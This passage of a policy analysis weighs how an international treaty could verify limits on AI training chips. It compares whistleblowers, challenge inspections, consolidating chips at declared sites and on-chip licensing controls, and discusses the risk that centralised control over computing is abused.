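A secret network of small sites is more exposed to informants than a single building, since technicians have to buy, install and repair equipment for every site. MIRI imagines a network of tens of thousands of sites and considers it impossible to guarantee that nobody would report it. This argument is persuasive for a training run at the scale of today's best models. But a year-long run just above MIRI's limit needs only two small sites, which a few trusted people could maintain.

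Researchers at MIRI have also reached different conclusions about how useful whistleblowers are against states. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification of clusters of every size down to 16 H100s, partly because they expect states to adopt such a treaty only if fear of AI is widespread. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates whistleblower programs highly effective against companies and other private groups but gives them a low rating against states, because a foreign program can't easily reach people inside a government project. The lower rating seems more realistic for a military project with a few dozen carefully chosen staff. The same paper gives a medium rating to a chip registry with location checks when used against states, and to challenge inspections when used against either states or private groups.

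#### Challenge inspections

An inspector who enters a suspected building can settle questions that no remote check can. Under the rules Scher and colleagues propose, the host country must open the building within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accused country and its accuser must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

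Twenty inspections are too few for random sampling. If a country had 20,000 small holdings and someone had emptied five of them, 20 random visits would have about a 0.5% chance of reaching one of the five. Challenge inspections can cover small holdings, the weaker half of the combination, only if inspectors learn where to go from an informant, a sales record or a group of chips that aren't reporting. Routine visits to small holdings would need a separate budget and different rules.

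The inspection procedure is fast enough for small holdings but can be too slow for large hidden sites. An accuser may first ask for an explanation, which the accused country has five days to give. By then, a site with 10,000 H100s could have finished a forbidden training run. An inspection might still lead to the chips being confiscated, but the model would already have been trained.

The worst flaw in the procedure is that the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. MIRI cites inspections by these two countries, whether random or prompted by suspicion, as one reason a secret network would probably be discovered. But the treaty text doesn't give either country a right to inspect the other without its consent.

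The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the host may not refuse. No state has ever used this right, so nobody knows whether a great power would respect it. The paper suggests similar international search warrants, so that domestic officials would have less opportunity to warn suspects. An international judge whom the host country had accepted in advance could approve the warrants.

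*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the most intrusive inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency rest on a voluntary agreement, so the states that cause most concern can decline them. It also cites Iran, where inspectors found violations but the consequences took decades to arrive. A treaty on AI chips would need a faster response, and a combined regime would be no better than any other at securing one. Its checks can show that a chip is missing, but other states still have to decide what to do about it.

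### Compared with using one method for everything

A state could avoid having two unequal halves by using one method for all chips. Full consolidation would move every AI chip to a declared site, even if its owner had only a few. Control through the chips alone would leave every chip where it is, including those in the largest clusters.

| Regime | Today | Once secure chips are common | Most likely way to fail |
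|---|---|---|---|
| Full consolidation | Most reliable for known chips | Still reliable, but hard to justify for small owners | Owners hide chips to avoid losing them |
| Combined regime | Good for large sites, weak for small holdings | Probably the most reliable overall | Small holdings secretly train together |
| On-chip control alone | Unworkable | Cheap and covers most chips | One flaw frees chips everywhere |

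Full consolidation, which allows no AI chips outside declared sites, would make violations easier to prove, because finding one chip elsewhere would be enough. Under a combined regime, inspectors would still have to show that a small holding was working with others. Full consolidation would also be easier for police and informants to understand.

Full consolidation would burden small owners and give them a reason to hide chips. A laboratory willing to register four H100s might falsely claim to have sold them rather than send them away. Each hidden chip would join the category that Koopmanschap and Barten consider hardest to police. Whether full consolidation would catch more violations today than a combined regime therefore depends on how many owners would obey it. It probably would if strictly enforced, but under weak enforcement a combined regime might leave fewer chips unaccounted for.

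On-chip control alone is by far the weakest choice today because current chips are too insecure to rely on. Scher and colleagues give firmware tracking only a supporting role, for clusters of roughly 16 to 100 chips, and consider it more useful against private evaders than against governments. It has a similar role in a combined regime. A state that used on-chip control as its main check on a data centre with 100,000 chips could lose control of all of them in one night.

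If nearly every chip were secured with licences and fixed sets, owners could no longer easily combine small holdings, and stolen chips would soon stop working. Moving a university's ten chips into a guarded building would then add little safety. Large sites would still be worth inspecting in case the secure chips had a flaw.

A combined regime would therefore work better in the long term than it would immediately. If states had to act this year, they could reasonably start with MIRI's threshold of 16, register everything below it, and require owners to accept visits if their chips couldn't support secure location checks. This would be stronger than MIRI's draft, but for known chips it would be weaker than moving them all to inspected sites.

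### Who would control the computing

Each regime gives somebody the power to decide who may use AI chips. Under full consolidation, the people who guard the buildings hold most of this power. Owners keep legal title to their chips, but an official can cut off the electricity or the connection. The power is at least visible, since it requires guards and a building, and people who lose access will know who took it away.

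Control through the chips is much less visible. Whoever issues the licences could disable thousands of machines in offices around the world without sending anyone there. Scher and colleagues include remote deactivation among the methods for declared sites, so that the Executive Council could disable chips when it couldn't verify compliance. They also mention stronger ways to discourage withdrawal from the treaty, though their draft doesn't include them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or all new chips could require approval from several countries to keep working.

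If a combined regime included licences, a government could lock a large company out of its data centre and stop a small laboratory's chips by refusing to renew their licences. Under MIRI's draft, it could use neither measure against the laboratory's chips. This also matters to small countries. MIRI proposes attracting countries to the treaty by offering access to the coalition's computing clusters and denying chips to those that stay out. A country that depended entirely on those clusters would have little room to disagree with the United States and China. Having a few hundred chips of its own, in small holdings, would give it a little more.

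#### MIRI's reply on authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is much more dangerous, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They think the treaty would prevent this and allow time to build better institutions. They add that governments already conduct surveillance, restrict exports and inspect nuclear plants, and that shared control, narrow legal powers and openness could limit abuse.

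The comparison is reasonable for someone who agrees that superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. Someone who thinks it is far off, or that several rival companies would build it at about the same time, has less reason to accept new government powers. Even on MIRI's assumptions, the reply shows only that the treaty is better than no treaty, not that a treaty with two systems of control is better than a treaty with one. If inspecting large sites already prevents most of the danger, supporters of licences for small holdings have to show that the licences would prevent enough additional violations to justify the extra government power.

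Shared control is also a limited safeguard. Requiring both the United States and China to approve disabling a chip protects each of them from the other. It does little for a newspaper that runs its own models on ten chips in a third country if both powers are indifferent to the newspaper or dislike what it publishes. Requiring an international vote to disable chips also wouldn't stop a government from using its copy of the chip register to find and seize the newspaper's machines.

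Ansari reports a more radical objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control of all distributed computing infrastructure. Mueller considers this unrealistic at best. The objection is exaggerated for a threshold of 1,000 chips, which affects few organisations. It would be much more serious if better algorithms pushed the threshold down towards ordinary computers, because the register would then have to cover machines that people also use for purposes other than AI.

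#### Checking small holdings without an off switch

States could get much of the benefit of a combined regime without giving anyone the power to disable small holdings. A location check reports where a chip is and can't stop it from working. A fixed set limits which chips can work together but lets the owner run anything on them. Neither lets officials cut off a particular user, as long as officials can't change the rules remotely.

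Baker and colleagues describe a similar compromise for licences. The state being verified would issue licences to its own chips through a small number of approved machines, and the other side would monitor all communication with those machines. The other side would see which chips were still in use but could not refuse a licence. This would protect China from an American off switch and the United States from a Chinese one, although it would leave each government in full control of its own citizens' chips.

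Domestic courts would have to provide the remaining protection. The regime could separate the agency that keeps the register from the one that can order a shutdown, which would also make it harder for one group of officials to falsify evidence and act on it. It could require a hearing before anyone disabled or seized a small holding, since there would usually be time for one when only ten chips were involved. At a site with 100,000 chips, a forbidden run would finish before the hearing did.
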